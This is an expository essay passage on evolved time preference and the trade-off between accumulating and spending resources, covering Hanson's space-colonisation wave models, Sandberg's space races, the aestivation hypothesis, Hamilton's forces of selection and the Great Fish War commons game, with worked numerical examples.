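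Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, assume a population that settles at the largest size its environment can support. The preferences that survive there make people act as if they were maximising the sum of every generation's wellbeing per head, without discounting later generations. These people follow the golden rule, saving the amount that gives the highest sustainable consumption per head. Collins, in *Natural selection and saving*, adds that harsh environments favour a stronger taste for saving in this model, which leads to thinly populated societies with a lot of capital per person.

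Hansson and Stuart treat children as genetic copies of their parents. Rogers's *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994) assumes sexual reproduction instead and gets a positive discount rate. Suppose a mother gives up something that would slightly improve her own survival, and her daughter receives the return one generation later, at the age the mother is now. In a stable population, mother and daughter have the same reproductive value at the same age. But the daughter has only a one in two chance of carrying a rare gene for making such investments, so the gene spreads only if she gains more than twice what her mother gave up. People should therefore want an investment to double in a generation. With a generation of 28.9 years, this is about 2.4% a year, which Rogers considers close to actual long-term interest rates. If daughters were genetic copies, the interest rate would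 equal the population growth rate.

Rogers also predicts that impatience varies with age. Using birth and death rates similar to those of nineteenth-century Utah, he calculated that a woman of 20 should discount a benefit five years away at about 6% a year, and should treat a benefit that arrives when she is 40 as worth about half as much as the same benefit now. Older adults should be more patient, and everyone should discount very distant benefits at about 2% a year.

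Rogers's interest rate of 2% has not held up well. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, point out that a woman of 20 can save for a newborn daughter over 20 years, and a woman of 30 over 30 years. If both followed Rogers's rule, money would have to double in 20 years and also in 30, which would require interest rates of both 3.5% and 2.3%. Most mothers would therefore make no transfer of this kind, and the interest rate would depend on details of survival at each age. Rogers also treats all daughters as equally valuable, although those who inherit more have better prospects. In Robson and Szentes's example, treating them as equal leads to too little saving. They keep the basic approach, and their own model still discounts a child's gains by half. In *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, Robson, Szentes and Iantchev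 (2012) present a later model in which the young may well be "too impatient" and the old "too patient".

Robson and Samuelson try to explain why people discount the future so steeply. If people discount at the population growth rate plus the death rate, our ancestors' discount rate should have been low, since their populations hardly grew and estimates of their yearly death rate run from 1% at age ten to 4% at sixty. But some studies of people today find discount rates of 12% to 20% a year. Robson and Samuelson suggest that part of the gap is explained by disasters that struck many people at once.

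Suppose that a population grows at 3% a year while 2% of adults die each year. About every 154 years, a disaster kills 99% of people at every age. Growth averages zero in the long run, and the expected death rate, including disasters, is about 2.6%. But the disaster leaves each lineage's share of the population unchanged, so it doesn't matter to selection whether a birth comes before or after it. In years without a disaster, delaying a birth by a year reduces its value by 3% because the population grows and by 2% because the mother may die. Selection therefore favours a discount rate of 5%, which is almost twice the 2.6% that the averages suggest but still well below 12%.

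An agent that wants to spend on its values has reason to do so before a shared disaster destroys its resources, so it should add the risk of that disaster to its hazard rate. But savers who ignore the danger hold the same share of total resources after the disaster as before.

Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, used this literature to predict that people's distant descendants will become very patient as people find ways other than sex to pass on information. Sexual reproduction favours some impatience, whereas selection favours the greatest possible patience in Blume and Easley's traders, who keep their wealth and strategy without mixing them with anyone else's. (Hanson credits Hansson and Stuart with the discount of a factor of two per generation, but that result matches Rogers's model.)

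### A frontier with no luxuries

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) applies similar reasoning to space settlement a million years from now. He assumes that technology has stopped improving and everyone has it. Useful resources are concentrated in scattered places such as stars, which he calls oases, and settlers send out "seeds" to start colonies at new ones. He also assumes that conquering a developed oasis takes more resources than it yields, and that no authority controls the settlers at the edge of the wave.

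Settlers differ in what Hanson calls personality, meaning their goals, plans and habits. Those who expand more slowly fall behind the edge, so after many generations nearly all the settlers at the edge use close to the fastest strategy. They put very little into luxuries that could instead have helped a colony grow or launch its seeds. Hanson thinks they could still find happiness and nobility in their lives. He adds that some settlers might gladly fall behind if they thought keeping up required too much sacrifice, but they would be rare at the edge.

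Resources far behind the edge, however, can hardly affect the race. A lineage that sometimes leaves a few settlers at a colony after its seeds have gone loses almost nothing, like the lineage in the table that spends 0.1% of its growth. These settlers can hold their oasis against latecomers and spread to deserted ones nearby. For a long time, what happens in the region then depends mostly on their values. Since selection against leaving them there is weak, Hanson regards their behaviour as largely arbitrary. They might spend a great deal on terminal values, but his argument doesn't make that especially likely.

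Hanson gives the full set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of describing at least 5% of our descendants well. A strong central government could change the outcome by keeping all settlers to one standard personality from the start. If the government waited until varied settlers were far away and moving fast, it could no longer threaten or reward them. The essay rests on a mathematical model of colonisation, and the next section covers an early version from 1998.

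### Values that change during the wait

Hanson's conclusion also depends on settlers having descendants and future selves with similar personalities. An agent that accumulates for 1,730 years before spending relies on this even more, because whoever controls the stock at the end has to want what the founder wanted. The founder can treat a change of values as another way of losing the stock and add its yearly probability to μ. If the saver in this section's opening example has a hazard of 0.05 and a further 5% chance each year of its values changing, it should stop accumulating at about 200 instead of 625.

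Rogers's formula gives the size of this discount. A mother discounts benefits to her daughter by half because the daughter shares only half of her genes. A founder can likewise weight benefits to a successor by the chance that the successor shares its values. If that chance is 99% per generation of 28.9 years, the discount is about 0.035% a year, far too little to make a founder with a 2% return spend early. If the chance is 50%, the discount is 2.4% a year, which exceeds the return, so a founder who values every unit of spending equally should spend everything at once.

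Selection does not preserve the founder's values. A lineage that plans to spend in a thousand years grows as fast as one that never will, so the plan doesn't affect which lineage gets larger until someone carries it out. Mutations accumulate for the same reason in biological traits that don't affect reproduction. Members of the lineage who begin spending too early fall behind the rest, while those who lose all interest in spending keep up. If 1% of the members who still plan to spend lose interest in each 30-year generation, and nobody regains it, then after 1,730 years 44% of the stock belongs to members who would go on accumulating for no further purpose.

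A lineage may also pass on its values without any plan to start spending. Hanson allows that settlers might inherit fixed habits, such as launching seeds a certain time after landing, and adapt them very little to circumstances. A lineage that inherited only the habit of reinvesting everything would have no reason to start spending when growth ended.

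## Space colonists who choose between local growth and expansion

Hanson's picture of a frontier without luxuries rests on a mathematical model he worked out ten years earlier. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) considers settlers who face much the same choice as an annual plant. A seed lands at an oasis and uses the resources there to build up capital. The colony can use this capital to grow further or to launch new seeds towards other oases. If it waits, it can launch more seeds, but rivals who launch sooner may reach the good sites first.

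Many earlier writers on the spread of alien civilisations relied on intuitions about motives. Some assumed that life fills every niche it can reach. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued instead that only peaceful societies survive the invention of doomsday weapons, and that such societies would expand slowly. Hanson asked which behaviour would be common at the edge of a wave of colonisation that had been expanding for a very long time, whatever the first settlers were like.

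### The fastest advance that a lineage can sustain

The model assumes that colonists' values vary or change over time, and that each colony acts on its own values. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it. Technology has stopped improving, and every oasis offers the same resources. Colonists care about the average number of seeds that survive and ignore how much that number varies. Hanson thinks this is reasonable when seeds far apart face separate dangers. He leaves out dangers that strike a whole region at once, such as a gamma-ray burst, which would give colonists a reason to hedge.

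A lineage's speed is the length of one hop divided by the time between landings, including the years of growth and flight. As in Hanson's later essay, the settlers at the edge are eventually those that advance as fast as they can without dying out.

Hanson's first result is that, at the edge, an average of only one seed per colony survives to found another. If two regularly survived, the colony could have launched a little earlier, or sent its seeds a little farther, and still replaced itself. Lineages that did this would pull ahead, and they would keep trading spare survivors for speed until only one seed per colony survived on average.

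Suppose that a colony's capital grows by 10% a year at first and more slowly as it uses up the best resources, so that after s years the growth rate is 0.10 × e^(−s/50). Building and launching a seed takes eleven times the capital it has on landing, because much of the capital goes into fuel, shielding and launch equipment. Seeds fly at half the speed of light, and 1% of those still flying fail in each light-year. If a colony launches N seeds, it can expect one to survive a flight of 100 × ln N light-years.

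| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | Length of hop (light-years) | Speed of advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.4 | 36 | 0.320c |
| 60 | 3.0 | 110 | 0.393c |
| 81 | 5.0 | 161 | 0.400c |
| 100 | 6.9 | 193 | 0.397c |
| 150 | 10.5 | 235 | 0.379c |

The lineage that launches after 81 years expands fastest. A lineage that launches after 60 years is less than 2% slower, but after 100,000 years it is about 700 light-years behind.

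If capital kept growing by 10% a year, there would be no best launch date. Everyone flies at the same speed, so the fastest lineage is the one that covers the most distance per year of growth. A colony that waits s years before launching covers 100 × (0.10 − ln(11)/s) light-years per year of growth, which keeps rising as s increases. Waiting longer spreads the waste over more years of growth, as it does for the salmon-like organism that loses part of its body in converting it to offspring. Hanson proves more generally that if seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, colonists at the leading edge don't launch until their growth starts to slow.

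He tentatively concludes that if the first of our descendants to settle space already have the preferences that selection would eventually favour, or want their own descendants to remain competitive, they should not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth there slows down. Historically, growth has tended to speed up instead.

A constant failure rate is a convenient reference case, but Hanson shows that it does not work behind the edge, where some oases are already occupied. If each further light-year is exactly as dangerous as the last, a seed always does better to fly on to emptier space than to land, so none would ever land. He therefore also models a travelling wave that keeps its shape as it moves. In that model, seeds land only when the danger per light-year is rising, and colonies still launch seeds only when growth is slowing.

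### Why a waiting colony loses ground

A seed is worth less the farther behind the edge it lands, because the oases within its reach are more crowded. In the example, each light-year farther back lowers a seed's value by 5%. The edge moves 0.4 light-years a year, so delaying a launch by a year lowers the seeds' value by 2% if they travel no farther.

This 2% works like a discount rate, although Hanson finds that colonists in a travelling wave have infinite patience about investments whose returns keep up with the wave. In the example, they would give up one landing at the edge today for slightly more than one landing at the edge a thousand years from now, if it were 400 light-years farther out. They discount only returns that fall behind the wave. He suggests that this might affect how colonists invest in research, although technology in his model never changes.

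Even a colony with infinite patience in this sense shouldn't wait forever at one oasis. It stays where it landed while the edge moves on, so it has to weigh its growth against the 2% it loses each year. Settlers who have already fallen behind lose less by waiting, and Hanson finds that each generation stays longer at its oasis than the one before. If the loss were 1% a year, a colony in the example should wait about 115 years.

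### All capital, then all seeds

So far the colony has launched all its seeds on one date. To test whether this is the best strategy, Hanson lets the colony divide its output between capital and seeds however it likes and turn existing capital into seeds at any time.

Let K(s) be its capital after s years, starting from 1, g(s) the growth rate of capital, and V(s) the value of the seeds that one unit of capital buys. The colony produces Kg a year. Whatever doesn't go into new capital, K′, goes into seeds, so the total value of all its launches is

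∫ [Kg − K′] V ds.

Write γ for the percentage rate at which V falls. Integrating the K′ term by parts, and assuming that the colony eventually launches everything or that what it keeps becomes worthless, gives

V(0) + ∫ K V (g − γ) ds.

V(0) is what the colony would get by launching its capital on landing, and the integral is the gain from waiting. Holding more capital adds to the total in any year when the growth rate g is greater than the discount rate γ, so the colony should then put all its output into capital. When g is less than γ, holding capital lowers the total, so the colony should hold none. If g starts above γ and later falls below it, the best schedule is to accumulate capital until g = γ and then turn all of it into seeds at once.

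With a growth rate of 0.10 × e^(−s/50) and a loss of 2% a year, the colony should switch from growth to launching when e^(−s/50) = 0.2, or s = 50 × ln 5, which is about 80 years. Its capital has grown 55-fold by then, and after the loss, the seeds it buys are worth 10.9 times what the colony could have launched on landing. Launching after 60 years would give 9.9 times, and after 100 years 10.2 times. The 80-year switch is within a few months of the date that gave the fastest advance in the table, because the 2% came from that race.

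The annual plant also switches abruptly from growth to reproduction, but it keeps its leaves and uses them to make seed for the rest of the season. A colony has no seed-making phase because it can turn its equivalent of leaves into seed. Its rule for when to switch is closer to the marginal rule for an organism without a deadline, with the speed of the expansion wave in place of the hazard.

In the calculation above, growth slows with time whatever the colony does. If growth instead slows because the colony uses up its best resources, launching early could help, since less capital remains to consume them. Hanson shows that this advantage is never enough to justify launching early, and that the single switch is still best as long as γ does not fall. But in his travelling wave γ falls with time, so the colony does best to keep a little capital growing, so that g and γ remain equal. If the 2%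 loss in the example shrinks by a thousandth of its value each year, the colony should launch 95% of its capital at the switch and keep 5%.

### Launching is reproduction

In Hanson's model, a colony switches from growth to producing offspring in its 80th year, which corresponds to an organism's age at maturity. A seed is valuable for the seeds its colony will launch, and so on through later generations. None of the colony's output goes to things it values for their own sake, so the model gives no date for when such spending would begin.

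It can, however, be used to work out how much spending would reduce a lineage's number of colonies. Suppose that one lineage in the example spends 1% of its capital on its own values before every launch, and otherwise keeps pace with the edge. It then has 1% fewer successors in each generation than an equal lineage that spends nothing. Crossing 100,000 light-years, about the width of our galaxy, takes 622 hops of 161 light-years. By then the spending lineage has 0.2% as many colonies as the other.

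Most settled space eventually lies far behind the edge, so what happens there matters more than life at the edge. In 1998 Hanson expected very few colonists to remain behind the edge, and those few to be in a hurry to catch up. He compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The model does not include his later idea that a lineage could permanently leave a few settlers behind while giving up little, though he lists slower waves with different preferences as a gap in it. A second wave from the same origin, moving at less than about 79% of the first wave's speed, would have covered less than half the first wave's volume when the first reached its limits.

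Hanson also uses the model to ask whether a wave of alien colonists could already have passed our solar system. Astronomers who surveyed 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that matter around each one intercepts less than 1% of its light. If collecting starlight is too slow to be worthwhile for colonists in a race, we should expect the light behind the wave to go unused. The model also predicts signs that nobody had looked for in 1998, such as a visible wall of activity at some distance and a nearby shortage of resources that allow fast growth. Without evidence of these, the apparent absence of aliens supports the model no better than it supports the simpler idea that no wave has ever passed.

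### Settlers who expand now and live well later

Settlers who want good lives can act like the patient savers in the previous section and spend nothing on those lives until there is nowhere left to expand. Their only added burden in the race to expand is carrying instructions for what to do afterward.

The delay from carrying instructions can be very small. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a blog post by a non-physicist on the engineering of settlement, suggests seeds of about 50 tonnes that fly at 0.9c. If the instructions weigh 50 milligrams, a billionth of the seed's mass, the same launch energy makes the seed slower by about one part in eight billion. After a flight of ten billion light-years, which takes about eleven billion years, it arrives a year and a half late. Obstacles or course corrections would probably cause far larger delays. If they scatter the arrival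 dates by a thousand years or so, the seed with instructions still beats an otherwise identical seed without them in 49.96% of races, instead of 50%.

The expansion of the universe limits how much this handicap matters, because it makes distant galaxies permanently unreachable. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* puts the limit at roughly 15 billion light-years. In an endless universe, the faster settlers' lead would keep growing until they surrounded the slower ones. With the limit, two civilisations that started near each other at about the same time, one wanting good lives and the other only growth, could end up with nearly equal territories. As the reachable space fills up, the first civilisation can also stop burning resources for speed, because settlers at the last oases have no farther sites to reach and so no reason to turn their stars into fuel.

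Such a plan is also possible in Hanson's many-generation wave, because a lineage that loses a billionth of its seeds in each of 622 generations loses less than a millionth in total.

The argument requires the instructions to survive, and selection won't preserve them any more than it preserves a founder's plan to spend. Digital copies are easier to protect than genes, since a colony can compare several copies and correct the errors. But *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* lists keeping seeds faithful to their original instructions as one of six requirements and sets it aside as a separate, harder problem. Settlers who postpone good lives must also be able to hold their oases in the meantime. And someone has to want the instructions enough to put them in the first seeds, even though the good lives would be billions of years away.

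*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), a later paper about civilisations that expand quickly and visibly, restates the opposing view that individual motives are mostly irrelevant once selection has acted over repeated episodes of expansion. This applies only to motives that change how fast settlers spread, and a plan for what to do after the race does not change their speed.

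### A few long hops or many short ones

How strongly selection acts depends on the number of generations, which depends on how far a seed can fly. In his 2008 essay, Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in a single voyage. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg instead argue that a civilisation could send replicating probes directly to a very large number of distant galaxies, using few resources by astronomical standards. Each probe would then send copies to the stars of its galaxy.

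This takes two generations instead of hundreds. The lineage that spends 1% of its capital before each launch has 98% as many colonies as its rival after two generations, but 0.2% as many after 622. Mutation also has fewer chances to produce settlers who are better at racing.

Which picture is right depends mainly on how often seeds fail in flight. At the example's failure rate of 1% per light-year, a colony must launch about 22,000 seeds for one to survive 1,000 light-years, and about 5 × 10^21 for one to survive 5,000. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* proposes sending 100 to 1,000 seeds to each target galaxy. For one seed in a thousand to survive a billion light-years, no more than about seven in a billion could fail in each light-year. The space between galaxies is much emptier than the space between stars, but nobody has built anything that could test a failure rate that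 low.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers two groups from the same civilisation competing to settle the universe. He assumes that they have reached the limits of technology and can turn matter entirely into energy, and that nobody can gain by seizing a claimed site, because its owner can destroy the resources first. If the groups are open about their plans, the one with more resources wins everything by sending seeds to the same places as its rival and using its extra energy to make them faster. The weaker group can concentrate its resources on a few targets, but a rival who knows of the plan can do the same.

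A weaker group can win by growing before it launches. In Sandberg's example, the stronger group owns 80% of a solar system's resources and uses them immediately in a race to a site 200 light-years away. Its seeds travel at 0.83c and arrive after 240 years. If the weaker group also launched immediately, its seeds would reach only 0.55c and arrive after about 360 years. By first collecting resources from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214 years.

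By Sandberg's formula, the best collecting time is about twelve years. If the weaker group collects for fewer than seven years, it has too little energy to overtake, and if it collects for more than 40, the stronger group's head start is too large. The formula assumes the new resources are usable as soon as the settlers arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg had estimated that developing a site takes about 40 years. Adding that delay would bring the total to 254 years, and the weaker group would lose this race. Over longer distances a 40-year delay matters much less, so growing first is usually better. The stronger group's mistake was to skip its own local growth.

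A group may also gain by waiting for better technology. On a flight of a billion light-years, a group that can launch at 0.9c now would arrive sooner by waiting for a seed that flies at 0.99c, as long as the wait is less than about 100 million years. Sandberg concludes that rational rivals might both wait until technology stops improving, which favours the richer one. The poorer group then has a reason to launch early and in secret.

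### The price of speed

Settlers in a race might also burn most of their resources as fuel. A seed's kinetic energy rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light, so overtaking a rival's seed at 0.99c by reaching 0.999c takes several times as much energy. If each side keeps trying to go faster than the other, both may have little left to enjoy.

The table gives the energy needed to launch a trillion 50-tonne seeds, assuming that the launchers waste none of it. The last column shows how much later than a light signal a seed would arrive after travelling a million light-years.

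| Speed | Energy per seed (multiples of its rest energy) | Output of the Sun needed for a trillion seeds | Arrival after light over a million light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.15 | 3 weeks | 1,000,000 years |
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 6 months | 111,000 years |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 2.3 years | 10,100 years |
| 0.999c | 21 | 8 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.9999c | 70 | 26 years | 100 years |

Each extra nine in the speed takes about three to five times as much energy and removes nine-tenths of the remaining delay. The energy does rise steeply, as those who fear a wasteful race say, but even the amount in the last row equals only 26 years of the output of a star that will shine for billions more. More speed also adds little territory. By the cube rule in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, seeds at 0.9c can reach about 72% of the volume available at the speed of light, and seeds at 0.99c about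 97%.

The expansion of space slows a coasting seed, but the rule assumes that a seed's speed is constant. Sandberg reports that a seed launched at 0.5c reaches 1.24 billion parsecs (about 4 billion light-years) if it coasts and 2.31 billion parsecs if it stops every billion years to regain its speed. Stopping increases the reachable volume more than sixfold, so pausing for local growth can be worthwhile even without a rival.

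Sandberg's formula for the launch itself can look alarming. If a group puts a share f of its available mass into seeds and converts the rest into energy, the seeds can travel at c√(1 − f²). To reach 0.995c, it has to burn 90% of the mass. But this is 90% of the launch budget, and a launch budget can be tiny compared with what the seeds will find. Sandberg estimates the cost of sending seeds to all 10^22 or so stars within reach at 0.96c. One solar system's mass would pay for about 54,000 tonnes of seeds per star. (His own figure is a tenth of this, apparently through an arithmetic slip.)

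He also finds practical limits beyond which extra energy is useless. Gas between the stars heats the front of a fast seed. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, though a long thin seed could go faster. Faster seeds also need more fuel if they brake with their own engines. Even with a perfect engine, a seed at 0.87c must weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload, and one at 0.995c about 20 times as much. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* proposes braking against charged particles with a magnetic field instead, so that seeds would not have to carry most of that fuel.

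Sandberg concludes that settlers would use only a very small part of the reachable resources to travel fast, with two exceptions. They might send enormous numbers of seeds to get past a region so dangerous that almost all of them fail. Rivals who have reached the speed limit might also send more and more seeds, treating each one as a lottery ticket.

The second exception could use up a lot of resources. Suppose two equal groups compete for one site, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the seeds sent. If the site is worth V and the groups spend a and b on seeds, the first group expects to gain Va/(a + b) − a. When both spend V/4, neither can gain by changing its own spending. Together they spend half of what the site is worth. With ten equal groups, the total is 90%.

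But this calculation assumes the groups can spend resources comparable to the prize before the contest ends. Two groups that start with one solar system between them cannot each spend resources worth a quarter of a distant galaxy. They could do so only if they had already developed some galaxies and were still racing for others, as in the many generations of Hanson's wave. The calculation also assumes that every extra seed is as useful as the last, but seeds that arrive after the site has an owner win nothing. Hanson's 1998 paper doesn't estimate what share of all resources the race would consume, but it predicts vast unused resources behind the wave's edge, which suggests that the share could be small.

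Sandberg warns that settlement could still be wasteful in other ways. Once settlers are far apart, nobody can enforce rules on them, so starting with bad rules or none could lead to major losses. He cites an argument that resources are worth far more if saved for the distant future, when the universe is colder, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. On that view, conflicts that make settlers use their resources early would waste much more than the fuel use does.

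*Against the Empire* (2008) treats Hanson's outcome as almost a reductio ad absurdum of expansion, and argues that we should avoid it because we can foresee it very early in our development. It also disputes that civilisations would expand by default, because travel between the stars will always take a lot of resources and fighting for occupied sites would take even more. This may well keep most civilisations at home. But Hanson's selection effect works with very few expanders, and *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* concedes that perhaps only a tiny fraction of civilisations would ever start a wave of expansion. Foresight can prevent the race only if it leads to rules that bind the first settlers before they are out of reach.

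## What could lead rivals to start spending

Agents that gather resources to spend later need their circumstances to change before they can start spending without losing out to rivals. Growth may run out, a deadline may approach, holdings may become safe from seizure, or the rivals may agree to stop accumulating. In Hanson's model, settlers keep racing as long as there are empty oases ahead, and in Cohen's, a plant never makes a seed if its season never ends. Rivals who draw on a single shared stock, by contrast, spend too early.

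### When selection stops opposing a loss

Evolutionary biologists can measure how strongly selection opposes a loss at each stage of life. In *The moulding of senescence by natural selection* (1966), William Hamilton asked how much a lineage's growth rate falls if a mutation kills some of its members at age x. Such deaths remove the births those members would have had later, but none of the earlier ones. Hamilton called what is at stake "expected reproduction beyond age a", a phrase that *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing* quotes. Rose, Rauser and colleagues (2007), in *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years*, write it as

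s(x) = Σ e^(−ry) l(y) m(y),

where the sum runs over all ages y after x. This is the Euler-Lotka sum without its earlier terms. Before the first brood it includes every birth and equals 1. It falls with each brood and reaches zero after the last.

For the songbird in the first section, s is 1 until the bird breeds at age two, 0.53 between that brood and the next, and zero once the bird has bred at three. Selection therefore opposes a mutation that kills 1% of yearlings about twice as strongly as one that kills 1% of birds between the two broods. It doesn't oppose a mutation that kills birds only after the second brood.

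Selection against spending a growing stock of resources follows a curve similar to Hamilton's. While rivals are still growing, a single bout of spending sets a lineage back by the same amount whichever year it happens, just as Hamilton's curve is flat before the first brood. Once nobody can claim more resources or take what others hold, a lineage that spends its income keeps the same share of the total as one that saves it, so selection favors neither.

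Hamilton's result that selection on survival falls to zero after the last birth assumes that an old animal no longer affects anyone else's reproduction. Roper, Green and colleagues (2023, *Inclusive fitness forces of selection in an age-structured population*) drop that assumption and find that selection can continue past that point, for example when grandmothers help raise the young. It can also favour an earlier death if that frees resources for relatives. Similarly, a settlement that has stopped growing but still supplies or defends growing branches of its lineage remains under selection, because its luxuries use resources that could help those branches grow.

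The end of selection doesn't itself push competitors towards spending. In large laboratory populations of flies, the death rate rises with age and then levels off. Rose and colleagues argue that selection at very late ages is too weak to affect one age differently from another, so chance decides which mutations persist. Others think the death rate levels off because the frailest flies die first, leaving sturdier ones. By Rose and colleagues' reasoning, agents freed from competition would do whatever they already happened to want, and only some might want to spend.

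### Stopping while a rival keeps growing

Suppose two agents hold equal stocks that grow by 2% a year when all gains are reinvested, and an agent can seize the other's stock only when its own is three times as large. If one agent spends all its yearly gains while its rival keeps reinvesting, the spender is safe for ln(3)/0.02, or about 55 years, because the rival needs that long to become three times as large.

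| Size advantage needed for seizure | Safe period at 2% growth | Safe period at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 4.8 years | 6 months |
| 1.5 times | 20 years | 2 years |
| 3 times | 55 years | 5.5 years |
| 10 times | 115 years | 11.5 years |

An agent that spends only part of its growth is safe for longer. At 2% growth and a threefold threshold, it is safe for about 549 years if it spends a tenth of its growth and about 5,500 if it spends a hundredth. Either way, it reaches the threshold after the equivalent of 55 years of full spending, and it regains none of this allowance while its rival reinvests everything.

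If growth never ends, an agent that values each unit equally accumulates forever and never uses even this limited allowance, because waiting always yields more.

Spending can be stable if both agents stop growing. Their stocks then stay equal, and both can spend their yearly gains indefinitely. If one secretly starts growing again at 2% a year and the other notices after ten years, the first is 22% larger. The other can then reinvest until the two are level again, so the first gains no lasting advantage from the spending it gave up. This works only if each agent can see the other's stock and respond in time. At 20% growth, ten years would be too late, because the rival would already be more than seven times as large.

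A limit on growth can also make spending stable, even if the rival never stops accumulating. Suppose each agent's own territory can hold a stock of at most K, and growth falls linearly from 2% a year to zero as the stock approaches K. No rival can then exceed K, so any stock above K/3 is permanently safe.

Whether the rival matters now depends on the other risks. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of losing everything for unrelated reasons, it should stop growing at K/4 under the marginal rule. But its rival could then seize its stock after about 110 years, reducing the agent's expected spending by a third compared with having no rival. The agent does better to grow for another 20 years, until it is just above K/3, which reduces its expected spending by only about 3%. If the unrelated risk is 0.5% a year, the agent should already grow to 3K/8 under the marginal rule, so the rival makes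 no difference.

This safety disappears if the rival conquers a third agent's territory. Its limit is then 2K, and the others need 2K/3 to be safe.

The end of growth is not enough to make rivals start spending if larger agents can still combine holdings by force. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives two reasons why competition might become harsher when growth ends. First, rapid technological change keeps altering which institutions have an advantage, so the most competitive ones have little time to spread. If technology stopped changing, they would have that time. Second, if wealth stopped growing while population kept growing, people might become too poor to spend much on anything but survival.

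### When everyone faces the same deadline

A shared deadline makes spending safe near the end. If stocks grow 2% a year and the threshold is a threefold advantage, two equal agents can both stop growing 55 years before the deadline, because neither could gain that advantage in time. Their own values may still favour waiting. An agent that values every unit equally should keep its stock growing until just before the deadline, unless there is a limit to how fast it can spend. If it can spend at most a tenth of its final stock each year, it has to start about ten years before the end.

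This safety depends on everyone facing the same deadline. A person with no heirs who expects to die in thirty years can spend freely, but this gives a neighbour with heirs no reason to do the same. Even a shared deadline gives little protection in the meantime if it is far away or its date is unknown.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose a reason to postpone spending that would eventually stop applying on its own. A computer must release at least kT ln 2 of energy to erase one bit of information, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. The radiation that fills the universe is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and cools as space expands. The same energy will therefore allow far more computation later, which explains the previous section's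 factor of 10^30.

A civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should gather resources and then lie dormant. Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that aestivate, or sleep through hot summers, and offer it as a possible explanation of why we see no aliens. Computers can avoid erasing most of their bits by running calculations backwards afterwards, but they still have to erase some to correct errors, which takes energy.

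Waiting for the universe to cool eventually stops helping because the universe has a lowest temperature, which Sandberg and colleagues estimate it will reach in about 1.4 trillion years. The best time to start might come sooner, in about 270 billion years. After that, errors would come mainly from quantum effects, which further cooling doesn't reduce. Either limit avoids what they call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", in which it is always better to wait a little longer. The same paradox arises when a stock grows at a steady rate and the risk of losing it is low enough.

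Their argument requires a civilisation to have solved its internal coordination problems, and they concede that it fails if nobody can protect a settled region from invasion. They also suggest that a long wait may be easy to bear, because a civilisation could hibernate and experience it as an instant. But hibernation doesn't reduce the risk of losing everything during the wait. If the civilisation values each computation equally, even a 10^30-fold gain makes the full wait worthwhile only if that risk averages less than about one in 20 billion per year.

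Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the physics. When a computer erases a bit, it has to move the disorder somewhere else. The energy this takes depends on the temperature of the sky only if the heat has to go there. A computer can also pass its disorder to any physical system that isn't yet as disordered as it could be, and waiting for a colder sky doesn't improve this exchange. Sandberg and colleagues mention this possibility, giving a store of aligned particle spins as an example, but they expect that making one would take work unless nature provides it. If such systems are plentiful today, a civilisation can use them now and has no reason to sleep.

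### Spending too early from a shared stock

In *The Great Fish War* (1980), Levhari and Mirman studied two countries that fish the same waters. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, restate the game. If there are x fish and the countries catch c₁ and c₂, the next season's stock is

(x − c₁ − c₂)^α,

where α is between 0 and 1 and an unfished stock settles at 1. Each country's satisfaction is the logarithm of its catch, and it values the next season's satisfaction at a fraction δ of this season's.

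A single owner would leave a fraction δα of the fish in the sea each season. With two countries, suppose that one of them leaves an extra fish. The next season's stock is larger, but the other country catches a share λ of whatever is there, so the first country keeps only 1 − λ of the benefit. Each country therefore acts as if it valued the future at δ(1 − λ) instead of δ. When both respond in this way, each catches the share

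λ = (1 − δα)/(2 − δα).

The table extends the same reasoning to ten countries, using α = 0.8 and δ = 0.95. It gives the long-run stock and catch as percentages of the unfished stock.

| | Share of fish left each season | Long-run stock | Total catch per season |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, or full cooperation | 76% | 33% | 8.0% |
| Two rivals | 61% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Ten rivals | 24% | 0.3% | 0.25% |

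With two rival countries, λ is about 0.19, so each is as impatient as it would be if it had no rival but faced a 19% chance each season of losing the stock. Both take a larger share than they would if they cooperated, and in the long run both catch about a third less.

The difference can also decide whether the stock survives. Amir and Nannerup consider fish that multiply by a constant factor a each season. With δ = 0.95, two cooperating countries take 5% of the stock in total and two rivals take about 9.5%. If the fish grow by 8% a season, the stock increases by 2.6% a season under cooperation and shrinks by 2.3% under rivalry. Rivalry wipes out a stock that cooperation would have let grow forever whenever a is between 1/δ and (2 − δ)/δ, here between about 1.053 and 1.105. (The paper prints the two growth equations in each other's place.)

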